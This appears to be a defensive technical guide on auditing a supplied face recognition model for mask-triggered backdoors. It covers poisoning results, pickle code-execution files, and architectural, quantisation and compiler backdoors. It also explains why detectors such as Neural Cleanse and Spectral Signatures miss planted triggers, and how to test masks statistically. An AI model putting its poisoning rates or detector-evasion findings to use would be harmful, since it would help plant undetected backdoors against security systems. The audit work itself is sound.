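With 100 people, digital sunglasses as the trigger and a false match rate of one in 1,000, the models rejected between 57.5% and 77.3% of genuine pairs in ordinary photographs without the trigger. A door access system that rejected employees this often would fail any acceptance test. The trigger was also unreliable, failing to match the target identity in 29.5% to 93.1% of the comparisons where it should have.

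Le Roux and colleagues got a very different result. They poisoned 5% of the training images, gave them all one label, and obtained attack success rates at or close to 100% on all five embedding models. The rate here is the share of pairs of different people, both wearing the trigger, that the model accepts as the same person. With a patterned covering as the trigger, one of the backdoored models, MobileFaceNet, scored 99.6% on a standard test of face pairs, the same as the clean version. On a harder test, at a false match rate of one in 1,000, the backdoored model rejected 7.6% of genuine pairs and the clean one 7.3%, so an acceptance test would hardly show a difference.

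The two set-ups differ in ways that probably account for most of this. A network trained to tell only 100 people apart can rely on features that distinguish those 100 but may be of little use for strangers. In Voth and colleagues' tests, errors on clean photographs were worst when the model was trained on the fewest people. For the FaceNet model with digital sunglasses, 91.1% of genuine pairs failed to match after training on five people, against 57.5% after training on 100. Le Roux and colleagues started from embedding models without a backdoor and trained them further on data with thousands of people, using losses with a margin. Their attack also had an easier goal, since two people wearing the trigger had to match each other, whereas Voth and colleagues required the trigger to lead to a particular identity.

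Voth and colleagues then designed Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss, a training loss for open-set models. Dane (2023) describes its two parts in an earlier thesis on the method, *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*. One part keeps the model's behaviour normal when there is no trigger, and the other trains the malicious behaviour when there is one. A classifier's clean loss only trains the model to identify people in the training set correctly, which is a weaker requirement than normal behaviour on faces in general. Dane reports that the new loss makes the attack highly effective.

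An attacker who uses a special loss has to control the training, as the contractor in the example does. Le Roux and colleagues' attack needs only poisoned images, so a data supplier could carry it out without the contractor's knowledge. With a small patch in the corner of the face as the trigger, poisoning 0.05% of the training images was enough for success rates above 99%. At 0.01%, the success rates fell to between 0.4% and 4.2%. The models trained on batches of 1,024 images, so at the lower share only about one batch in ten contained a poisoned image, and Le Roux and colleagues suspect that the network forgot the trigger between those batches. For this reason, they recommend capping the number of training images per person.

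### From the model to the door

A backdoored embedding model is only one part of a system, and the other parts can get in the way. Le Roux and colleagues combined two detectors, two liveness networks and five embedding models into 20 pipelines and tested 15 attack scenarios, with at most one backdoored network at a time. They summarise each result as a *survival rate*:

$$\text{survival rate} = AP_{\text{detector}} \times FAR_{\text{antispoofer}} \times FAR_{\text{extractor}}$$

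The first factor is the detector's average precision on faces with the trigger, a measure of how reliably it finds them. The second is the share of detected faces that the liveness network accepts. The third is how often the embedding model matches two accepted faces from different people.

For the patterned covering on MobileFaceNet, in a pipeline with one of the two liveness networks (AENet), the calculation is

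$$0.986 \times 0.204 \times 0.979 = 0.197$$

A backdoor that works on 97.9% of the pairs that reach the embedding model succeeds in 19.7% of attempts on the full system. The liveness network stops most of the other attempts. The table compares this case with others whose pipelines are built from the same three designs.

| Backdoored network | Trigger | Detected | Accepted as live | Matched | Survival rate |
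|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | Patterned covering | 98.6% | 20.4% | 97.9% | 19.7% |
| Embedding model | Wave pattern over the whole face | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| Liveness network | Glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Detector | Wave pattern over the whole face | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| None | Patterned covering | 97.6% | 24.9% | 97.1% | 23.6% |

The most successful attack in the table puts its backdoor in the detector and leaves the embedding model unchanged. When a face carries the trigger, the detector reports its landmarks as if the face were tilted by 30 degrees. The alignment step then produces a crooked image, unlike those the later networks were trained on, and the clean embedding model gives many such images similar embeddings. If the contractor also supplied the company's detector and liveness network, an audit of the embedding model alone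 could miss the backdoor.

These percentages depend heavily on the liveness network. When Le Roux and colleagues replaced AENet with the other liveness network, the detector attack fell from 93.4% to 0.9%, while the attack with the patterned covering rose slightly, to 23.5%. They name the simplicity of their liveness networks as one of the study's main limitations. Adding a network that rejects poor-quality face images raised the survival rate of the patterned covering to 45.1%, because the images that passed the quality check were much more likely to pass as live.

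The formula also counts detection and liveness only once, which fits an attacker who tries to get in after the accomplice has enrolled. If the accomplice's photograph also had to pass these checks in a single attempt, and the two attempts were independent, the 19.7% figure would drop to about 4%. The checks are less of an obstacle to an accomplice who can keep trying or can upload a photograph.

To test a physical trigger, Le Roux and colleagues trained MobileFaceNet to respond to a beige sticky note and photographed ten people holding one, nine times over two days. The attack worked through the full pipeline about 70% of the time when they compared photographs from the same day, but only around 20% of the time when the photographs came from different days. They attributed the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting. The lower figure is closer to real use, since people normally enrol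 on one day and come back on another. It is still far too high for a system that controls a door, particularly if an attacker can try more than once.

### False matches in an honest model

The last row of the table describes a system with no backdoor in any network. Two different people wearing a certain pattern still matched 97.1% of the time, almost as often as in the backdoored model. The pattern comes from Chen, Shen and colleagues' Facial Identity Backdoor Attack (FIBA), which, despite its name, does not change the model. An accomplice enrols wearing the pattern on a printed patch, and others later wear the same patch to pass as the accomplice.

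The attack exploits the fact that embedding models depend on a small part of the face. Chen, Shen and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of photographs of different people and blanked out the same region in both. Covering the eyes or nose made the pairs look much more alike to the model, while covering the mouth or cheeks had less effect. They then filled the covered region with a pattern chosen by optimisation. If $f$ is the embedding model and $x \oplus p$ is photograph $x$ with pattern $p$ in the patch region, the main part of their objective is

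$$\max_p \ \mathbb{E}_i \, \cos\big(f(x_i \oplus p),\, f(x_v \oplus p)\big)$$

where $x_v$ shows the accomplice and the $x_i$ show other people. Both faces wear the pattern, so the optimisation only has to make it outweigh what is left of each face. A conventional adversarial patch, worn by the attacker alone, has to imitate the accomplice's bare face, which is harder. Chen, Shen and colleagues designed both kinds on one model and tried them on five others. With celebrity portraits for both design and testing, the conventional patch succeeded 24% to 69% of the time and FIBA at least 98%.

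Across six untampered models and four collections of photographs, different people matched at most 1.53% of the time without the patch and between 52% and 100% of the time with it. In a test of the printed patch on commercial services, five volunteers enrolled with a patch and five others tried to pass as them, which gave 25 attempts per service. Twenty-four attempts succeeded against ArcSoft, 24 against Face++ and two against Huawei.

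The patch worked best around the eyes, so it differs from the face mask of the running example, but an attacker can wear both. Chen, Shen and colleagues tested three face recognition devices with liveness checks, all advertised as recognising people in face masks. With the patch alone, the attackers succeeded in 5 of 25 attempts on one device and in all 25 on another. When they also wore an ordinary face mask, they succeeded in all 25 on every device. The mask hid most of the face that the patch had left visible, so the system had little besides the patch to compare.

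Even a pattern that nobody has optimised can cause false matches if it covers the eyes. In the table's glasses row, the embedding model has no backdoor, yet it matched 62.5% of pairs. Another clean model in the same position matched only 23.8%. The threshold in these tests was probably lenient, since the first model also matched 2.9% of pairs whose only addition was a small patch in the corner of the face.

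If two people wearing the same patterned mask match each other, the model may have a backdoor, or the pattern may also mislead models without one. Testing the mask on independently obtained models can help distinguish these cases. A FIBA pattern is likely to cause false matches in several of them. An arbitrary object such as the sticky note has no such general effect, so if it makes people match only in the contractor's model, tampering becomes much more likely. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* develops a more systematic way to compare embedding models.

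## Fixing what is being audited: files, origin and access

The company has to settle exactly what it is testing before anyone photographs an employee in a mask. In the running example, the contractor's delivery might contain a weights file, the code that defines the network, a script that crops and aligns each camera picture, and a list that matches each output number, such as 12, to a name. Changing any of these can affect who gets through the door.

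The auditor first copies the delivered files to a machine cut off from the company's network and records a *hash* of each file, a short number computed from its contents. In practice, any change to a file changes its hash, so the auditor can tie every later result to the exact files delivered.

### Files that run code

Opening the weights file can be dangerous. Many models come in Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding the model. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which one instruction imports the function that runs operating system commands and a later one calls it with the attacker's command. The command runs as soon as someone loads the file, and it could steal data or tamper with the auditor's tools. Data-only formats such as Safetensors cannot contain such instructions.

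Pickle is still common. *PickleBall* (2025) found it in 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face. Qin and colleagues looked only at popular repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found it in 9.3% of them, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

A restricted loader reduces the risk by allowing only functions on an approved list. But it also rejects some harmless models, and the restriction can fail. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that an attacker could run commands through PyTorch's restricted loading mode in version 2.5.1 and earlier.

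A scanner inspects the instructions without executing them. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files in Qin and colleagues' tests. Another scanner, ModelScan, missed every example of a new attack that edits one of Python's lookup tables so that an innocent-looking number stands for a dangerous function. Qin and colleagues' own scanner caught all 92 malicious files in their collection and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones.

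Asking the contractor for Safetensors is simpler. But neither a safe format nor a clean scan can show whether the patterned mask triggers a backdoor, because a trained backdoor consists of ordinary weights.

### Hashes and signatures

If the contractor publishes a hash next to the download, a match shows that the file arrived intact. It doesn't show who made the file, since someone who breaks into the website can replace both the file and the hash. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) adds that a checksum supplied with a malicious file is no evidence that the file behaves harmlessly.

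A digital signature ties the files to a particular signer. The contractor computes it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that lists the hashes of all the files in a delivery and signs the whole list once. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its public catalogue this way since March 2025. The company should get the public key through a separate channel, because an intruder who replaced the files could also replace a key posted beside them.

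The list of files has to be complete. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that people often sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave the surrounding code and configuration open to change. An attacker could then edit the list of names without changing the signed weights.

Even a complete signature protects the files only from when the producer signs them to when the recipient checks them, according to CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition on AI security. An insider could alter the model between training and signing, so CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. For the company, a valid signature largely rules out tampering by the download host or anyone who intercepted the files. It does not rule out a backdoor planted by the data supplier or the contractor, because the contractor's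 signature would be just as valid on a backdoored model.

### Code around the weights

Gu and colleagues assumed that the buyer specifies the network's structure and would notice an added part. In the example the contractor supplies the structure too, so it could contain an *architectural backdoor*, an idea introduced in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022). The attacker adds a branch to the network that outputs zero on ordinary images and overrides the normal result when the trigger appears.

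Retraining doesn't remove such a branch, because its logic lies in how the operations connect, not in the learned weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes an experiment in which Langford and colleagues reset all the weights of a backdoored model and retrained it on clean images. The architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while an ordinary backdoor in the weights worked less than 2% of the time.

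Reading the code is a weak check. Childress and colleagues cite a study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), 14 reviewers saw clean and backdoored versions of two models, and most preferred the backdoored version of each. After a warning that a backdoor might be present, one reviewer found it in one model, nobody found it in the other, and several marked harmless parts as suspicious.

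Even if the source code is clean, a compromised export tool can add the branch when it converts the trained model to another format, so the auditor has to inspect the exported network as well. Automatic scanners can help, but Childress and colleagues warn that these scanners often miss a backdoor whose logic is spread over several layers.

If the contractor used a standard design such as ResNet50, the auditor can avoid most of this work by taking the network definition from an independent source and loading only the contractor's weights into it. The names and shapes of the weights should match exactly, and the rebuilt model should give practically the same scores as the delivered one on clean photographs. The company then deploys the rebuilt version, which has no place for an extra branch. It can replace the cropping and alignment script in the same way. A backdoor in the weights would remain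 in the rebuilt model, so the later tests are still necessary.

### The form that will run at the door

The model that arrives is often not quite the model that runs. To save memory and time, engineers commonly *quantise* a model, which means rounding its weights to a small set of values. A simple 8-bit scheme replaces each weight $w$ by

$$Q(w) = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s), \qquad s = \frac{\max |w|}{127}$$

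If the largest weight is 1.27, the step $s$ is 0.01. Two weights of 0.304 and 0.306 then become 0.30 and 0.31, so a difference of 0.002 grows to 0.01. Rounding shifts each weight only slightly, but an attacker who knows the rounding rule can choose millions of weights so that the shifts meaningfully change the model's output only when the trigger is present.

*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) added a term to the training loss so that the model would not respond to the trigger at full precision but would respond after rounding. On small images of ten kinds of object, the attack success rate was 9% to 29% at full precision and 96% to 100% after rounding to 4 bits. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) replicated the attack with a success rate above 90% at 8 bits. The attack doesn't require the victim to use unusual software. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial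 Frameworks* (2021) activated dormant backdoors using the default settings of two standard conversion tools.

Compressing a model can stop checks from detecting a backdoor. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, put an ordinary backdoor into two image classifiers and searched for it with Neural Cleanse, the trigger inversion method of Wang and colleagues. The search flagged both models at full precision and neither at 8 bits, although the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. Neural Cleanse looks for a label that an unusually small pattern can produce. In one of the models, the pattern for the target label had a size of 215.6 at full precision, against a median of 282.1. After compression, the pattern for every label had a size of 27.9, probably because the rounded weights no longer gave the search a useful gradient. The study covered only two models and one kind of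 trigger, but it is a good reason to search the full-precision weights and test behaviour on the compressed version.

The company should also do the compression itself. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) planted a backdoor just by choosing which weights to round up and which to round down. The backdoor worked every time on a VGG16 model and lowered its accuracy by 0.8%.

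If the contractor insists on supplying the compressed file, the company can try to reproduce it from the full-precision weights and compare hashes, but suppliers usually give too little information for this. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 popular repositories of compressed language models and found that none recorded everything needed to rebuild a file exactly. After working out the missing settings for four of them, they rebuilt seven of eight files bit for bit on one common type of processor. A match shows that the file was made from the full-precision weights with the stated settings, but a backdoor already in those weights would carry over unchanged.

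Compilers, which turn a model into fast code for a particular machine, create a similar gap. They change the order of additions, and because computers round after each step, $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured differences below one millionth in ordinary models. They also built models that amplify such differences when a trigger is present. The trigger had no effect before compilation, when four detectors found nothing, but it worked every time once the models were compiled with unmodified commercial compilers.

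The processor matters for the same reason. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) altered image classifiers so that a chosen image got one label on one Nvidia graphics processor and a different label on another. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time for nearly all pairs of processors. It is poorly suited to a door camera, because it targets a few particular images and the camera never takes quite the same picture twice. But the precaution takes little effort, so the auditor runs the final behaviour tests on the door computers, with the compiled model and the real detector, alignment and liveness steps, and records the processor and software versions.

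### What each level of access permits

How far the audit can go depends on what the contractor hands over.

| Access | Methods it permits | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Tests with masked faces; blending a picture with others to see whether the name persists | The weights, and trigger inversion in its usual form |
| Weights and some clean photographs | The above, plus trigger inversion, weight analysis, and compression and compilation by the company itself | The images that taught the model its behaviour |
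| Weights and a reference model | The above, plus direct comparison of the two models | The training images |
| Weights and training data | Everything in the second row, plus a search for covered faces under one name, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures | Proof that these are the images the contractor really used |

Trigger inversion usually needs the model's weights because it follows the gradient of the model's scores with respect to the image. A service that returns only names doesn't provide that gradient.

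Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for poisoned images in the training set. Both run every training image with a given label through the model and record the activations of a late layer, a list of numbers $r_i$ for image $i$. Activation Clustering divides the lists for each label into two groups. If "person 12" splits into a large group and a clearly separate smaller one, the smaller group may be the poisoned images. Spectral Signatures finds the direction $v$ in which the lists for a label vary most and gives each image the score

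$$\big((r_i - \bar r) \cdot v\big)^2$$

where $\bar r$ is the average list. Images with the highest scores are the suspects.

Neither method can work without the poisoned images. When Pandey and Ye ran both on clean images alone, neither flagged a backdoored model, even at full precision. The company's 2,000 bare-faced photographs would not work either.

Having the training images may not help much if the trigger is a worn object. Wenger and colleagues tested two methods of finding poisoned images, Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, on their photographs of volunteers. With a bandana as the trigger, Spectral Signatures found 45% of the poisoned images and Activation Clustering found 42%. Across the six triggers they tested, Activation Clustering also had a false positive rate of 58% to 74%, so it was at least as likely to flag a clean image as a poisoned one.

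Removing nearly half of the poisoned images does little to stop the attack. When Wenger and colleagues removed the images that Spectral Signatures had flagged and retrained the model from scratch, attack success fell by less than 2%. If the training set held about 143 poisoned images, about 79 would remain, which is more than Chen, Liu and colleagues needed for their attack.

Wenger and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the overlap they measured in neuron activity, which leaves no clear separation between genuine and poisoned images. Their set-up may have added to the difficulty. With ten people and a quarter of the training images poisoned, the target's label would have held roughly 43 genuine photographs and 143 poisoned ones, so a method that flags the smaller group would flag the genuine photographs. The methods might work better against a supplier who poisons only a few images.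 If the trigger is a mask, a simpler check is to count the covered faces under each name, which would expose the contractor's poisoned images if they are in the data the company receives.

### What to ask for, and what to test

The company's requests to the contractor follow from these checks:

- all the files of the system, including the detector and the liveness network, with one signature over the complete list;
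- the full-precision weights in a data-only format, and the name of any standard design they fit;
- the settings, software versions and sample images used for compression, if the contractor compresses the model;
- the source of any model the contractor started from, and the names of everyone who supplied data or did the training;
- the training images, or at least the number of covered faces under each name.

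The contractor can answer falsely, for example by removing the poisoned images before handing over the data. CoSAI therefore recommends that producers sign both the files and their statements about how they made a model and what properties it has. The contractor can't later deny having made a signed statement, though the statement may still be false.

The company also needs to write down the claim that the audit will test. "The model has no backdoor" is a poor choice, because no finite set of tests could confirm it. A more useful version for the door system would be:

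> When the files on the signed list run on the door computers at the agreed settings, the model does not identify any employee in any mask from the test collection as the same wrong person in more than 5% of photographs. A search for unknown mask patterns finds none that works on this model but fails on comparable models.

The 5% is an example, and the company should set it according to how much harm a false entry could do. The limit applies to each wearer separately in case the backdoor is one-to-one. The second sentence is there because the contractor's patterned mask is unlikely to be in anyone's test collection. If the contractor later replaces any file, its hash will no longer match the signed list, and the company will have to test the claim again.

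## Testing the model on masked faces

The most direct test of the company's claim is to photograph employees bare-faced and in many different masks, run all the pictures through the door system, and compare the names it returns. The bare-faced picture is the control. If the model correctly identifies person 57 bare-faced but returns "person 12" for a masked picture of them taken a minute later with the same camera and lighting, the mask is the likely cause.

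Suppose 50 employees are each photographed with and without one particular mask. The model names 48 of them correctly without the mask but calls them "person 12" with it, and nobody changes in the opposite direction. If the mask had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and the probability of all 48 going this way would be $1/2^{48}$, about one in 280 trillion. The paired pictures therefore show that the mask changes the model's answers. To find out why, the auditor needs many kinds of masks and a list of the wrong names.

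### Choosing the masks

Testing starts with ordinary masks, because many of them will probably set off the backdoor if the attacker did nothing to narrow the trigger. NIST has published the largest measurements of how masks affect face recognition, and its choice of masks is a reasonable start. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) used white, light-blue, red and black masks, in a wide shape and a rounder one like an N95 respirator. They also varied how high the mask reached, from below the nose to just under the eyes.

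Each of their masks was a single colour, so the company has to add patterned ones itself, with stripes, checks, flowers, company logos, lettering, and a printed mouth and chin. It should include masks that fit badly, since a loose mask looks a different shape on camera. It should also include sunglasses, hats and scarves, because they have all served as deliberate or accidental triggers in experiments, and nothing in the contractor's file indicates that the trigger is a mask.

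Pairs of objects are harder to test. The two-object backdoors that Raj and colleagues built rarely respond to either object alone, so testing each object separately would miss them. Ten masks, five pairs of glasses and five hats make 125 pairs of objects of different kinds, which are too many to photograph on every employee but easy to test with digital overlays.

As many employees as possible should wear each mask, in case the backdoor works for only one of them. People from outside the company can help detect a backdoor that works for everyone. In Pasquini and Böhme's *Trembling triggers*, the backdoored model gave the target label to 89% of the people it was trained to recognize when they carried the trigger, and to almost 100% of strangers who carried it. A classifier without a backdoor also gives every stranger some employee's name, so here too the auditor compares each masked picture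 with an unmasked one of the same person.

### Real masks and drawn ones

NIST drew masks on 5.2 million photographs by computer (*Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020). The researchers used a free program to locate 68 landmarks on each face, then used the landmarks to draw a solid shape over the nose, mouth and chin. The company could draw 50 different masks on each of its 2,000 test photographs, producing 100,000 images without calling anyone away from work. Each masked image would also differ from its original only in the mask, whereas two separate photographs of a person always differ in other ways too.

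Masks drawn onto photographs don't reproduce all the conditions at a real door. A drawn mask is fitted to each face, while real masks come in a few sizes. Ngan and colleagues also warn that a dark mask may make an automatic camera brighten the whole picture and overexpose the area around the eyes, and that some cameras may fail to focus on a masked face. A backdoor trained on photographs of a real mask may depend on folds and shadows that a drawn mask lacks.

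It makes sense to test many masks in drawn form and the most likely candidates in real form, with some tested both ways to check that the results agree. Pasquini and Böhme did such a check with their printed square. They compared each photograph with a clean one of the same volunteer, onto which they had pasted the digital square in the same position. If the model returns much the same names for the drawn and real versions of a dozen masks, the company can put more trust in the results from the thousands of drawn images.

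The auditor should record "no face found" as a separate result. Ngan and colleagues found that some algorithms failed to process close to 100% of masked images. If the door system's detector finds 10 of the 50 faces wearing a particular mask, only those 10 test the model for a backdoor, and counting the other 40 as passes would overstate the evidence that it has none.

### How much accuracy an honest model loses

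Most of NIST's figures are for the *false non-match rate*, the share of pairs of photographs of the same person that a system fails to match. The first study, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), appeared in July 2020 and tested 89 algorithms submitted before the pandemic. It compared bare-faced application photographs with border photographs that had masks drawn on. The best algorithms failed on about 0.3% of bare-faced pairs and on about 5% when the mask reached nearly to the eyes. Other algorithms that failed on less than 1% of bare-faced pairs failed on 20% to 50% of masked pairs.

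By November the researchers had added 65 newer algorithms. The median failure rate on masked faces was about a quarter lower than in the first study, but some algorithms that did well on unmasked faces still failed on 10% to 40% of masked ones. For the median newer algorithm, a mask below the nose multiplied the failure rate by about 6, one at the usual height by about 20, and one close to the eyes by about 30. Wide masks caused about 1.5 times as many failures as round ones. Many algorithms did worse with black and red masks than with white and light-blue ones, and Ngan and colleagues could not explain why.

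Those numbers are now mostly out of date. Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a vendor's summary of NIST's continuing test as of December 2023, lists 263 submissions. The lowest false non-match rate was 0.60% on masked faces and 0.13% on unmasked ones. The page gives the false match rate as one in a million, ten times stricter than in the 2020 reports, so accuracy has improved more than the percentages suggest. Neurotechnology has an interest in the comparison because its own submission placed third on masked faces, with 0.75%.

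*Masked Face Recognition under Different Backbones* (2026) tested several network designs on 100,000 pairs of masked faces and found that accuracy still fell considerably, though two small vision transformers, a type of neural network, remained highly accurate. Models built for masked faces did much better than general-purpose ones.

A model without a backdoor may therefore fail on fewer than 1% of masked faces or on nearly half of them, depending on how its developers trained it. These tests compared pairs of photographs, so the percentages don't carry over exactly to a classifier with 100 names, but error rates would probably still vary widely. If the contractor's model misidentifies a quarter of the employees in masks, it may be a poor choice for a workplace where people wear them, but the company has learned very little about whether the model has a backdoor.

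### Where the wrong answers go

A mask hides part of the face, which lowers the right name's score in a classifier without a hidden trigger. The name of a colleague who resembles the visible part of the face may then score higher. Different wearers resemble different colleagues, so the errors spread over many names. The wrong name also tends to win by a small margin. If it scores 5, the right name 4.5 and the other 98 names 0, the classifier gives the wrong name a probability of only 44%.

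A backdoor makes the model misidentify different people as the same person, usually with high confidence. The repeated name is a more reliable sign than the confidence. Classifiers can be confidently wrong about unusual images even without a backdoor, and a printed trigger can make a backdoored model less confident, as Pasquini and Böhme found.

Suppose the company tests 10 mask styles on 50 employees each, with one photograph per person in each style, for a total of 500 images. The table shows invented results for two models that each get 125 images wrong.

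| | Honest model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on masked faces | 75% | 75% |
| Errors per style, out of 50 | 8 to 17 | 5 to 12 in nine styles, 48 in the tenth |
| Most errors on one name | 5 | 48, all "person 12" and all in the tenth style |

If 125 errors fall at random on 100 names, each name gets 1.25 on average. Some get none and a few get four or five by chance, as in the left column. Person 12 gets 48 errors, about 38 times the average, and all of them come from one style.

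The auditor still has to account for testing many combinations. Ten styles and 100 names make 1,000 combinations, and the most extreme of 1,000 counts will look unusual even if the model has no trigger. The *Bonferroni correction* is a simple remedy. The auditor multiplies the probability of the observed count by the number of combinations and reacts only if the product is below 0.05.

With a quarter of the answers wrong and an even spread, the probability that any one image yields a particular wrong name is $q = 0.25/100 = 0.0025$. The probability of at least $k$ such errors among the 50 images of a style is

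$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{50} \binom{50}{j} q^j (1-q)^{50-j}$$

For three errors, the probability is 0.00028, or 0.28 after the correction, so three employees in the same mask being misidentified as the same colleague is unremarkable. For four, it is 0.0000082, or 0.008 after the correction, and the auditor should take a closer look. For 48, the corrected probability has more than a hundred zeros after the decimal point.

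A number that small mainly shows that the assumption of evenly spread errors is wrong, and that assumption may not hold even for a model without a trigger, because some faces attract more mistakes than others. If one name received a fifth of all errors, $q$ for that name would be 0.05, and it would take 11 errors among 50 images to pass the same test. Forty-eight is far above that too, but a count of six or seven would be inconclusive. The auditor can estimate how uneven the errors normally are from the other nine styles, or by testing an independently obtained model on the same pictures.

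The calculation treats the 50 images as independent evidence, so each should show a different person. With ten photographs each of five people, the test could produce ten errors on person 12 just because one of the five looks like person 12 when masked. Ngan and colleagues similarly point out that a second attempt at a door may not help a masked person if the failure is a systematic property of the algorithm.

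When a mask stands out, the auditor photographs new people wearing it, because it was picked for having the most extreme count of many, and that count may be partly chance. The auditor then changes one feature of the mask at a time. If the model misidentifies one photo as person 12 when people wear a plain mask of the same cut, but 45 when they wear a grey copy of the pattern, it is responding to the pattern rather than to its colours or the covered mouth. These tests don't rule out a natural backdoor or a pattern that also fools models nobody has tampered with.

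### What zero errors can establish

Perhaps no name stands out in any style. How much that is worth depends on the number of photographs. If the backdoor worked in a share $p$ of them, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ independent photographs would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest $p$ that the result leaves reasonably open:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

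Zero failures in 50 photographs of one mask bounds the failure rate for that mask near 6%, with 95% confidence. Pooling all 500 photographs gives a bound of 0.6%, but only on the average rate across the ten masks. One mask could have a failure rate of 5%, and the average would still be 0.5% if the other nine had no failures. To bound the rates for all ten masks at once with 95% confidence, the auditor should use 99.5% confidence for each, which replaces the 3 in 3/50 with 5.3 and gives a bound of about 10%.

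The company's stricter claim is that the model does not identify any employee in any tested mask as the same wrong person in more than 5% of photographs. By the same rule, testing this takes 60 photographs of each employee in each mask, or 60,000 for 100 employees and ten masks. At one picture every two seconds, photographing each employee would take 20 minutes, and photographing all 100 would take about 33 hours. The pictures should also differ in angle, distance and light, ideally over several days, because 60 nearly identical frames provide little more evidence than one.

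A smaller first round can find the backdoors that matter most. Three photographs per employee and mask, 3,000 in all, can exclude a backdoor that works more than about 63% of the time for that person in that mask. An attacker who wants to open a door would probably want a backdoor at least that reliable. The company can then reserve the long sessions for masks and wearers that produced odd results and, if the budget runs out, for the employees with access to the most doors.

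The rule applies only when the count is zero, and ordinary mistakes can raise the count. If one particular wrong name turns up once, the rule's numerator rises from 3 to about 4.7, and keeping the bound at 5% takes about 95 photographs instead of 60.

The bound also applies only to the masks that people wore in the test. Zero failures in 60,000 photographs with ten shop-bought masks would not lower the estimate for the contractor's patterned mask, because none of the photographs contains it. With a fixed budget, it is therefore usually better to add masks than to add photographs of the same ones, at least until the collection includes every common type.

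### Testing systems that compare faces

A system that compares faces by similarity doesn't output names, so the auditor can't count wrong ones. The equivalent test is to put the same mask on different people and measure how often the system matches them as the same person. The auditor compares pairs of different people with neither masked, one masked, and both wearing the same mask.

NIST's measurements provide a baseline for comparing pairs of photographs with a mask on neither, one, or both. With the threshold fixed, drawing a mask on one photograph usually lowered the false match rate by less than a factor of two. Drawing masks on both raised it for most algorithms, to between 10 and 100 times the rate without masks. Two algorithms, from the companies Idemia and Pensees, had about the same rate in all three conditions.

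| Two different people | Most honest algorithms | A model whose trigger is this mask |
|---|---|---|
| Both bare-faced | 1 in 10,000 (set by the threshold) | About the same |
| One in the mask | Slightly fewer | About the same, or many matches with one person's record |
| Both in the mask | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Nearly all |

Fifty people in the same mask form $50 \times 49 / 2 = 1{,}225$ pairs. At the table's rates for models without a backdoor, between one and twelve of those pairs would match by mistake. Nearly all of them would match in the backdoored embedding models that Le Roux and colleagues trained.

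An auditor who doesn't know how often models without a trigger falsely match masked faces could raise a false alarm. Twelve false matches is far more than the 0.1 expected at the threshold, but it is in line with NIST's results for masked faces. Those results come from plain drawn masks, though, and a busy pattern might raise the rate further even in a model without a trigger. To check, the auditor can run the same pictures through a second model from another source, or compare the pattern with a plain mask of the same shape.

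The 1,225 possible pairs of 50 people are not independent trials, because each person appears in 49 of them. It is more cautious to apply the rule of three only to pairs with no person in common. Fifty people make 25 such pairs, and if none of them falsely match, the upper bound on the false match rate is 12%. Keeping the similarity values is also useful, because the company may later change the threshold.

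If all employees enrol bare-faced, a masked visitor can get in when the model falsely matches their face to a bare-faced record. Models without a trigger usually make fewer of these false matches than false matches between two bare faces. An increase with masks is therefore a warning sign even when the rate is low, especially if the matches involve a single employee's record.

### How close the test mask has to be

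The company will almost certainly never have the exact mask the attacker used, so it matters how the model reacts to similar ones. To study this kind of variation, Pasquini and Böhme moved, turned, resized, sheared, recoloured and partly covered their coloured square before adding it to photographs, and recorded how often the model still returned the target label.

For most of the changes, the attack's success fell steadily as the square differed more from the original. Misplacing the square and covering part of it did the most harm. Shrinking it hurt much more than enlarging it. Removing the inner or upper-left part reduced success far more than removing the same number of pixels elsewhere. Adjusting the sharpness or resaving the pictures as JPEGs had almost no effect. Some changes helped the attack, including higher contrast, a more opaque square, and a shift towards the middle of the picture.

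The success rate stayed at 50% or higher after every change that was too slight for a person to notice. A copy of the attacker's mask from another print shop would therefore probably still work, while a different pattern in similar colours might work some of the time or not at all.

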